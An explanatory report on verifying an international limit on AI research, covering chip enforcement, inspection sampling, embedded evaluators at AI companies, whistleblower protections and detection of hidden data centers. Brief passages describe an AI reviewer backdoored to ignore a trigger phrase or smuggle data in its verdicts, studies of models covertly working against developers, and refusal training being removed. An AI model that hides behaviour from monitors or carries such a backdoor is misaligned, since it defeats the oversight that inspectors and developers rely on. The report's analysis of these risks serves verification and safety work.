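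To qualify for the list, a model would have to be incapable of restricted research or reliably refuse to do it. Developers could filter its training data, train it to forget certain skills or train it to refuse, but Scher says all of these methods have serious robustness problems. As an example, he describes an agreement that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and caps its score on tests of AI research. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5% would still be 750 billion tokens of code, so the agreement would rely heavily on the tests, and evaluators cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

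The chips would then have to enforce the list. The closest precedent is digital rights management (DRM), the copy protection on films, music and software, which Scher says has a poor track record. A DVD player has to contain the means to unlock a disc, but it belongs to the person the lock is supposed to restrain. In 1999 programmers published a tool that anyone could use to remove the encryption from DVDs. A data center's owner also physically possesses the chips, and a state has far more resources than a film pirate. A state that found a flaw in one chip could probably exploit it in every chip of that type.

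Inspectors would have some advantages over film studios trying to prevent piracy. A pirate needs to copy a film only once, while a secret research program has to keep running an unapproved model for weeks or months. Studios can't inspect DVD players in people's homes, but inspectors could visit a declared facility, record its traffic and compare its outputs with those of the approved model. They should therefore test a chip's report that it is running an approved model. They could do none of this on undeclared compute, where anyone with a capable model's weights could run it, approved or not.

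## Inspecting laboratories and data centers on site

At a declared facility, inspectors can check the records against the building, the machines and the people who run them. Most of this work would resemble a financial audit, in which auditors check a warehouse against its stock list and a sample of payments against the invoices.

### The first days of a visit

Suppose a data center has declared 100,000 H100s. Inspectors pick some serial numbers from the declaration and look for those chips in the racks. They also pick chips at random on the floor and look for their serial numbers in the declaration. Only the second check can expose undeclared chips, because the first looks only for chips on the list. If the building also held 6,000 undeclared chips, a random sample of 50 from the floor would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

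The inspectors then trace the cables, because the wiring determines which machines can exchange data fast enough to train a large model together and where data can leave the building. An undeclared cable might bypass the network taps or join two halls that the operator had declared as separate clusters.

Next, the operator freezes the job log, and the inspectors draw a random sample of jobs from it. For each job, they ask for the code, data, model and result, and for the identity of the person or agent that started it. Suppose the log lists one job as a product evaluation. The inspectors find that an agent launched it, trace the agent's instructions to an entry in a team's task list, and learn from the entry that the team wanted to compare two training methods. They can then ask the team's members separately what the work was for.

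Inspectors can establish a job's purpose more easily if the laboratory had to state it beforehand. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations register their research plans with the inspectorate, which could screen them automatically. If a prohibited experiment still took place, either the inspectorate misjudged the plan or the laboratory did unregistered work, which is itself a flagrant violation. A sampled job that matches no registered plan is therefore suspicious even before inspectors judge its content. But it is hard to predict what research will lead to, so the inspectorate would approve some plans it later regretted.

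### How many jobs to check

If a share p of the jobs violate the agreement and inspectors pick n jobs at random, the chance of picking at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% violations and 300 jobs, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. To find the sample size needed for a 95% chance, inspectors can divide three by the share of violations they want to detect.

| Share of jobs that violate | 30 jobs checked | 300 jobs checked | 3,000 jobs checked |
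|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If tracing one job takes an hour, one inspector would need about seven and a half weeks to trace 300 jobs and almost a year and a half to trace 3,000. Inspectors who recognize only half of the violations they see need to check twice as many jobs to get the same result.

Inspectors also have to decide whether to sample log entries or chip-hours. A prohibited training run might use 1% of a site's chip-hours but appear as only one of 100,000 entries in the log. A random sample of 300 entries would have a 0.3% chance of including it. If the inspectors instead picked 300 chip-hours at random and looked up the job each belonged to, the chance would be 95%. Sampling chip-hours would miss most small experiments, however. That matters little for a compute cap, but it is a serious gap when checking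 a ban on research, so inspectors checking a ban should sample both ways.

This calculation holds only if the list is complete. Suppose the site ran 100,000 jobs, 1,000 of them prohibited, and the operator left 900 of those off the list. The other 100 make up about 0.1% of the listed jobs, so the chance that a sample of 300 includes one falls from 95% to 26%. If the operator left out all 1,000, the inspectors could check every job on the list and find nothing wrong.

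Inspectors can test whether the log of computing work is complete by picking a chip and a minute at random, then checking whether the logged work accounts for the power the chip was drawing. If unlogged work took up 1% of all chip time, 300 random picks would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The test requires a power sensor that the inspectors trust, and it covers only the chips in the building.

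### Routine visits, residents and short notice

An operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it, so routine visits are best for checking records whose hashes the inspectorate already holds and things that are hard to change quickly, such as the number of chips and the wiring.

Inspectors who stay permanently are harder to prepare for, and they learn what normal operation looks like. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes something similar for selected AI organizations, with auditors supplied by the inspectorate. He also considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices and, where governments fear this isn't enough, secured workplaces without personal devices. A cheaper option is to require the organization to keep meeting notes, code changes and job records and give inspectors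 whichever they request, but Scher thinks this would provide weaker evidence than having auditors on site.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, then reduce the number of inspections as tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips improved. The nuclear precedent is less helpful on the politics, because a resident inspector at an American nuclear plant reports to the American government, whereas one at an AI laboratory might report to a body that includes the host country's main rival.

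Short-notice inspections are meant for places where someone suspects a violation, including undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one, but no state has ever done so. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and a government that finds nothing loses credibility and may face a demand in return. An AI agreement could reduce these political risks by giving each side a fixed number of short-notice visits a year that need no stated reason. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on this basis, though only at declared sites.

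Scher suggests using warrants to search homes, offices and computers, issued by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Research is difficult enough that people tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search has a reasonable chance of finding written evidence.

Inspectors would also need to get into an AI site faster than a chemical one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A state could not dismantle a large cluster in those five days without attracting attention, but it could easily delete files. The parties should require operators to preserve all records from the moment of notice, and treat missing records as a violation.

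### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since the fall of 2026, outsiders have worked inside two frontier AI companies under arrangements that resemble permanent inspection. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify promises to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators' role would include checking that a company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents.

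Anthropic announced in October that METR was the first to receive this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

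METR had already been at Anthropic since August, assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. At an hour per job, the same effort could trace about 1,100 jobs, well short of the 3,000 needed to look for violations as rare as 0.1%.

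The access gave METR grounds to question Anthropic's judgment. After reading a private version of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

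OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is more limited. It began in November with four organizations: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and that the whole falls short of Altman's promise. The other two have published their terms:

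| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
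| Limits on publication | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the group can publicly explain the limits on its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

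Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessor groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The contact rule would seriously handicap an inspector checking a research limit, because such an employee could not privately mention a project missing from the log.

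These arrangements were designed for safety assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw, but under a research limit it would give a violator time to stop the work before the other government heard about it. An inspectorate would also need to choose its own staff and have a right to the complete job log. Still, outsiders working inside a company can find things its own staff have missed, as when testing by METR (2026) revealed gaps in a developer's internal monitoring.

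### What a rival could learn

The central objection to inspections is that they would show a rival what a laboratory most wants to protect. This concern has already limited what outsiders can learn, even when the evaluator is friendly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A reader who trusts METR may accept the conclusions anyway, but a government that has given up its own research in return for another country's restraint would probably want to see the evidence.

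Secrets that take up more data are generally easier for a laboratory to protect. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so guards can do a lot to protect them by keeping inspectors' devices out of the building. A training method may be only a few lines long, so an inspector can memorize it. Military work is also sensitive because a single prompt might reveal what a country is planning.

Under managed access, the inspected side may restrict what inspectors see but must try to satisfy them by other means. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. Chemical inspectors can do without the computers because they can examine the plant and take samples, but in an AI laboratory nearly all the evidence is on the computers. The operator could black out customers' names and sensitive numbers in the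 code, but one of those numbers, such as a better learning rate, might be the whole result of a prohibited project. The parties would also have to agree on who decides what to hide.

Managed access is more promising for military data centers under a compute cap. Inspectors could count the chips without reading the logs, and the agreement could deduct every chip-hour they were not allowed to examine from that country's research compute allowance. Governments would then have a reason to keep their secret facilities small. This would do little to enforce a ban on research, since even eight chips can support useful experiments.

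Another option is to use inspectors from third countries that both sides accept. A government could show them more than it would show a rival's inspectors, and they would report only whether a site complied. However, few people outside the United States and China can judge frontier AI research, and many of them may have worked for the companies they would inspect or hope to do so later. An inspectorate would need rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, like those in OpenAI's protocols for its assessors. It would also have to guard against intelligence services recruiting its staff. Even if the inspectors were honest, each government would have to rely on their word. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead supports independent verification by the United States and China.

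Scher proposes the remaining reply, which is to have an AI do the reading and report only findings that bear on compliance. Programmers already use AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot to look for bugs, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted. The parties could load the reviewer onto machines in the facility with no outside connection and have it examine the sampled jobs. They would then release its verdicts and erase everything on the machines. A memory wipe like the one Amodo has tested could help confirm the erasure.

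The form of the verdict limits how much can leak. Yes-or-no answers on 300 jobs carry at most 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. That is too little to hold a useful program but enough to hold several learning rates, if someone had built the reviewer to disguise them as verdicts. Releasing only the number of violations would lower that limit to just over eight bits, but the inspectors would not know which jobs to investigate.

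Inspectors would also need proof that the review took place every time it should have, which Scher lists as an unsolved difficulty.

Neither side has an obvious reason to trust the other's AI reviewer. If an American company supplied it, Chinese officials might suspect that the company had trained it to ignore any file containing a certain phrase. Each side could test the reviewer on code it had written, including some prohibited code, but the tests would probably not include the phrase. The parties could run two reviewers, one from each side, and send every disagreement to a joint panel of people. A violation would then go undetected only if both reviewers missed it. But either government could train its reviewer to falsely flag the files its own experts most wanted to read, and the panel would have to open them.

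## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering

Employees can tell inspectors about a laboratory whose files the inspectors would not otherwise know to request. Scher lists eight mechanisms against covert projects and thinks the first two, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, would probably work best. Neither needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could have whistleblower programs and interviews ready in less than a year.

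### How many people would know

The value of human sources depends on how many people a secret project needs. Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors named in the announcements and technical reports of six leading models. Some companies publish no such lists, so the researchers estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and tens of millions may know the basics. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter for frontier AI.

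A large secret project would have to recruit from this group, and any recruit might talk. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 95%.

However, nobody knows q, the chance that a given insider reports in a given year, and the Soviet biological weapons program suggests that it can be tiny. That program ran for more than 14 years before a defection exposed it to the West. If a hundred people at each of 40 facilities understood the work, there was one decisive report in about 56,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 300 people would have a 0.5% risk of exposure each year. But Soviet scientists had no protected channel for reporting and could rarely travel abroad, so a good channel should raise q.

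### A channel that people would dare to use

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with their families and close associates. Whistleblowers could report anonymously to the international inspectorate, and no contract could forbid them from doing so. Member governments would offer them asylum, travel documents and secure transit. Asylum has to cover the family, because a state can punish relatives who stay behind. The United States has adopted similar measures before. A 1949 law allowed it to admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

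The recipient of a report also has to be independent of the accused state. The draft requires the inspectorate to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. These requirements conflict, because a report can identify its source even without a name. If only four people know about a cluster, a report that mentions it must have come from one of them. The inspectorate should therefore be able to withhold a report from the accused government, at least until inspectors reach the site. Under the draft, they might never reach it, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of a council on which both governments sit.

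Scher and Thiergart add that the channel must withstand intense state surveillance. Some of the other checks conflict with this, because monitoring software on researchers' work devices could reveal an employee's message to the inspectorate. Staff therefore need a way to report away from work.

The inspectorate then has to check whether a report is true. Some whistleblowers will be mistaken, and others may want money or asylum. The Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The United States used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A rival government could also plant a report to get inspectors into a military site.

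Inspectors should ask for details they can check, such as an address, a chip's serial number or a document. If the laboratory has already filed hashes of its records, inspectors can hash a leaked record and look for a match, which would show that the record is genuine. A record without a match might be forged or might come from work the laboratory never logged, so inspectors would need a second source.

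### Rewards on the SEC's model

Scher models rewards on the whistleblower program run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The program has awarded more than $2.2 billion since it began in 2010, and the largest awards ranged from $37 million to $279 million, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). By the end of fiscal 2023, it had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, an average of about $5 million (SEC, *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*).

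SEC whistleblower payments vary greatly from year to year, so an engineer deciding whether to risk a career could not count on any particular sum. Payments fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $60 million in fiscal 2025 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*). Awards more than doubled the following year (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

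The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 whistleblowers. It can ban anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five people that year. It also reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. A whistleblower program for AI would need a similar rule, since a whistleblower could otherwise let a violation grow in the hope of a larger reward. The SEC reduced four more awards because the whistleblowers had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI inspectorate might do better to offer such people an amnesty, because the researchers on a secret project know the most about it.

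A reward set as a percentage of sanctions is worth nothing if the sanctions are never paid. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower saved the SEC considerable resources but got no award because the agency hadn't collected any money. A government caught running a secret project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so the parties to the agreement would have to fund rewards in advance. The SEC's fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, enough for about 64 awards of $5 million.

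Scher and colleagues mention payments to whistleblowers only as a possible addition to their draft, since governments may see this as paying citizens to defect. An accused government would also cite the payment as a reason to disbelieve the whistleblower.

### What the law protects now

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law gave him little protection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies, and existing laws mostly protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, which rarely include AI risks. California's SB 53 protects AI safety disclosures, but only about risks of more than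 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, so it would probably not cover a report of one forbidden experiment on eight chips.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive them (congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill has stalled. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House had passed its version of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November Democrats were still fighting an unrelated provision (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats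 push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

Even a good law may not prevent retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case.

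Recital 172 of the EU AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. People who report breaches of an international research limit would probably be protected only after the EU had written the limit into its own law.

Much less is publicly known about protection for AI employees in China. China widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover more documents and data related to national security, so prosecutors might treat a report about a state project as spying. China was still among the five foreign countries from which the SEC received the most tips in fiscal 2025, but reporting securities fraud is much less dangerous than reporting a secret state laboratory.

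American secrecy law causes a similar problem. Grassley's proposal covers disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, so it helps if a company is cheating but much less if the government is. An employee who told foreign inspectors about a classified project could go to prison. The parties would have to change their secrecy laws so that employees could lawfully report to the inspectorate. Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. He cites a 1973 directive by the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, that told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

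### Interviews and signed statements

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers. An official from the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of that official. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the researchers' safety. The home government's official could perhaps watch through a window without hearing the conversation.

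Interviewing all 5,000 technical staff for two hours each once a year would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time inspectors. Interviewing 70,000 people would take almost 80 inspectors. Interviewing everyone also protects sources, because a government would quickly suspect anyone who had asked for a meeting. If the staff have rehearsed a story, inspectors may notice that their accounts agree with one another but not with the job log.

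Lie detectors would add little. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all personnel, but Scher, citing a 2003 National Research Council review, notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. If ten of 5,000 researchers worked for a secret project, a test that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 15% of the others would flag eight guilty people and about 750 innocent ones. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but testing makes more sense for a few people already under suspicion.

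Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned. The idea is based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. He calls the method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

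The value of a signed statement of compliance depends partly on who chooses the signatories. If 20 of 1,000 employees know about a forbidden project, the company can pick five who don't. If inspectors instead choose five at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them knows. With fifty, the chance is almost two-thirds. An employee who knows might still lie, but the lie would be a crime, and a refusal to sign would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

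### Following people and money

Intelligence services can look for projects that nobody reports. To monitor known laboratories and researchers, Scher suggests intercepting their communications, talking to people close to them and searching financial data for signs of chip rentals or hiring. To find unknown projects, a service would first work out who might run one. It might notice several specialists leaving for the same obscure employer, frequent trips to one remote town, or a company with no products that pays as much as frontier AI labs. It could then check these clues against satellite images and power records.

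All these signs can have innocent explanations, and a research ban would add another, because thousands of people might change jobs or stop publishing to comply with it. Tracking former researchers' jobs, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, would let inspectors concentrate on people whose new jobs they could not confirm. Governments could also pay researchers to stay in visible, peaceful jobs. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did this for former Soviet weapons scientists.

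Publications can reveal less careful violators, some of whom might publish forbidden results for ideological reasons. The IAEA already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officers pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers for its chips. Stings would make people suspicious of real offers, but they might also make employees wonder whether the whistleblower channel was a trap.

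### When agents do the research

A project run by AI agents has fewer researchers who could report it, but a hidden data center would still need people to build, power and guard it. An electrician may not know what the agents are working on, but reporting the data center's location is enough, because under the draft any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a violation, whatever it computes. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments interview technicians who know how to build data centers.

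The table compares three hypothetical projects. It assumes that everyone involved knows enough to report a violation and is equally likely to do so.

| Secret project | People | Chance of a report in a year if q = 1% | If q = 0.1% | At the Soviet rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 researchers and 200 site staff | 500 | 99% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 10 researchers, many agents and 200 site staff | 210 | 88% | 19% | 0.4% |
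| 3 researchers with agents on eight chips | 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.005% |

Moving the work to eight chips in an ordinary office reduces the risk of exposure much more than automating the large project does. The table probably overstates the risk of exposure for the large projects, because a state would choose loyal staff and tell most of them as little as possible.

Developers might also train models to refuse work that breaks international agreements. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024, given a few years of research. But a state that had the weights could try to remove the refusals through further training.

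### Silence and surveillance

An absence of whistleblower reports can mean either perfect compliance or a failed reporting channel. The inspectorate can test for failure by counting minor reports, such as complaints about late declarations or missing serial numbers. If none ever come from a country with hundreds of declared sites, employees there are probably afraid to report or have never heard of the channel.

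A government that records where AI researchers work, whom they meet and what they say in interviews could use the same files against dissidents or journalists' sources. Scher thinks whistleblower channels pose little risk of such misuse. The risk from monitoring grows with the number of people covered. Tracking a few hundred critical specialists is already intrusive, and extending it to everyone with basic AI knowledge would put tens of millions of people, including students, under surveillance. The parties could reduce the risk by limiting the list to people with specified skills or recent jobs, deleting old records and letting researchers challenge their inclusion before an independent judge. In a country without independent judges, foreign inspectors would have to hold the list, which would give a rival's intelligence service a directory of people to recruit.

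## Finding undeclared computing clusters

A secret project's chips need a building, electricity and cooling, even if nobody on the project talks. Outsiders' chances of finding the chips depend mostly on how many there are, so inspectors need to know how few chips an automated research project could use and still matter.

### The smallest useful project

A secret project needs some chips to run its agents and others for their experiments:

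chips = (agents × tokens per second each ÷ tokens per second per chip) + experiment chips

Suppose 10,000 agents each produce 50 tokens a second, and one H100-equivalent chip serving many agents at once produces 500 tokens a second in total. The agents would then need 1,000 of these chips. Adding 1,000 for experiments brings the total to 2,000. Running around the clock, the agents would work as many hours a week as 42,000 people with 40-hour jobs.

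*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of about one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 megawatts per 1,000. The project's 2,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need 2 to 2.6 megawatts.

The token speeds are assumptions, and the speed per chip is the least certain because it depends on the model and on how much the agents read. Dean and Larsen's sample log entry for internal inference implies only about 38 tokens a second per H100. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

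| Change to the example | Chips for agents | Chips for experiments | Total | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2–2.6 |
| 1,000 agents | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1–1.4 |
| 100,000 agents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 11–14 |
| Agents wait for results half the time | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.5–2 |
| 38 tokens a second per chip | 13,200 | 1,000 | 14,200 | 14–18 |
| 10,000 experiment chips | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11–14 |
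| 100 agents, eight experiment chips | 10 | 8 | 18 | 0.02 |

The smallest project would have to use a fairly small or heavily compressed model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, would fill 25 of them.

Newer chips would make any of these projects harder to notice. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, chips four years newer than the H100 would run the 2,000-chip project on 0.3 to 0.4 megawatts.

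### What a tenth of the compute can do

By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training. The hidden project would have about 1/425 of that research and training compute.

According to a July 2026 calculation made with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a developer with a tenth of its research compute would take about six times as long to get from one capability milestone to another as it would with all of it (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times). The calculation assumes the same proportional cut to compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs.

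Progress at first slows tenfold, because the developer trains with a tenth of the compute. But its software keeps improving, so each operation achieves more, and progress partly recovers until capabilities grow as fast as software efficiency. The lasting slowdown N depends on r, the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and on β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find:

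N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If ideas never became harder to find, β would be 0 and the slowdown, N, would equal r. If they became harder to find very quickly, N would approach 10. With r = 3.5 and β = 1, for example, N is √35, or about 5.9.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast software is improving now. Another important input, how strongly that improvement depends on experiments, came from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. This probably overstates how well the smaller project would do, since a real developer sometimes has to start again from scratch.

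A tenth of OpenAI's research compute would still be 85,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 85 to 110 megawatts. If every further tenfold cut slowed progress by another factor of six, the 2,000-chip project would advance about 110 times more slowly than OpenAI. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests a small hidden site could not win a race against an unrestricted developer.

But an agreement would also restrict the other developers. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Plan A, a proposed US–China deal under which AI development would continue in the open, and report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. With a 15% cap, a company of OpenAI's size would still have 255,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, over a hundred times as many as the hidden project. A complete ban would remove this protection, because even a slow hidden project would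 gain ground while the other developers made no progress.

### What shows from outside

Analysts find data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but gives off ten megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A cluster of 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

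The best evidence for these limits comes from a test of a satellite image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It found every data center above ten megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The 2,000-chip project would fall in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but those pictures show the same ordinary equipment, and taking them requires access to the airspace.

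Electricity records can narrow the search because data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines. There are also between 335 and 1,325 data centers above ten megawatts worldwide, and at least 10,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit every site with unusually high power use, including aluminum smelters, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data center.

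A state could also hide its power use from utilities by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough to power 100,000 H100s. Sensors near an underground site might pick up vibration from its fans and compressors, but inspectors would first need to know where to put the sensors. Inspectors would also struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, according to Baker and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its chips, outsiders cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

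### Following chips from the factory

Counting chips does not depend on the size of the building. The United Nations brief reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for the chips that existed when the agreement began.

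Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared facility, and production would stop at any plant they could not monitor. Each government would file a register of its clusters, with locations, serial numbers and network connections, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, since an owner could otherwise falsely declare working chips broken.

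Inspectors could then subtract declared chips, destroyed chips and small lawful holdings from the number of chips made. They could check the number made by counting memory stacks. If a chip design uses six stacks, six million stacks should match a million chips, apart from breakage.

This accounting has to be extremely accurate. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9% of that computing power, the rest would be enough for the 2,000-chip project.

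A register also needs physical checks. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cites reporting by The Information that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection put copied serial numbers on other servers. An inspector who only compared the labels with the register would have found nothing wrong.

A location check built into the chip is harder to fake. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner reveals only a rough location, and nobody has to visit. But someone who extracted the key could reply from elsewhere, and a chip with no outside connection could not reply. Inspectors could treat a missing reply as a reason to visit, provided they knew who last had the chip.

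Scher and colleagues say existing chips lack the firmware needed for location checks. Governments could bundle it with security updates, but owners could decline to install them. The researchers expect it to take another two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a competent state. Until then, they would use location checks mainly against private violators.

The table gives the smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents, that researchers consider each method useful for finding. The satellite figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the others come from Scher and colleagues' ratings, which assume a government is searching its own territory.

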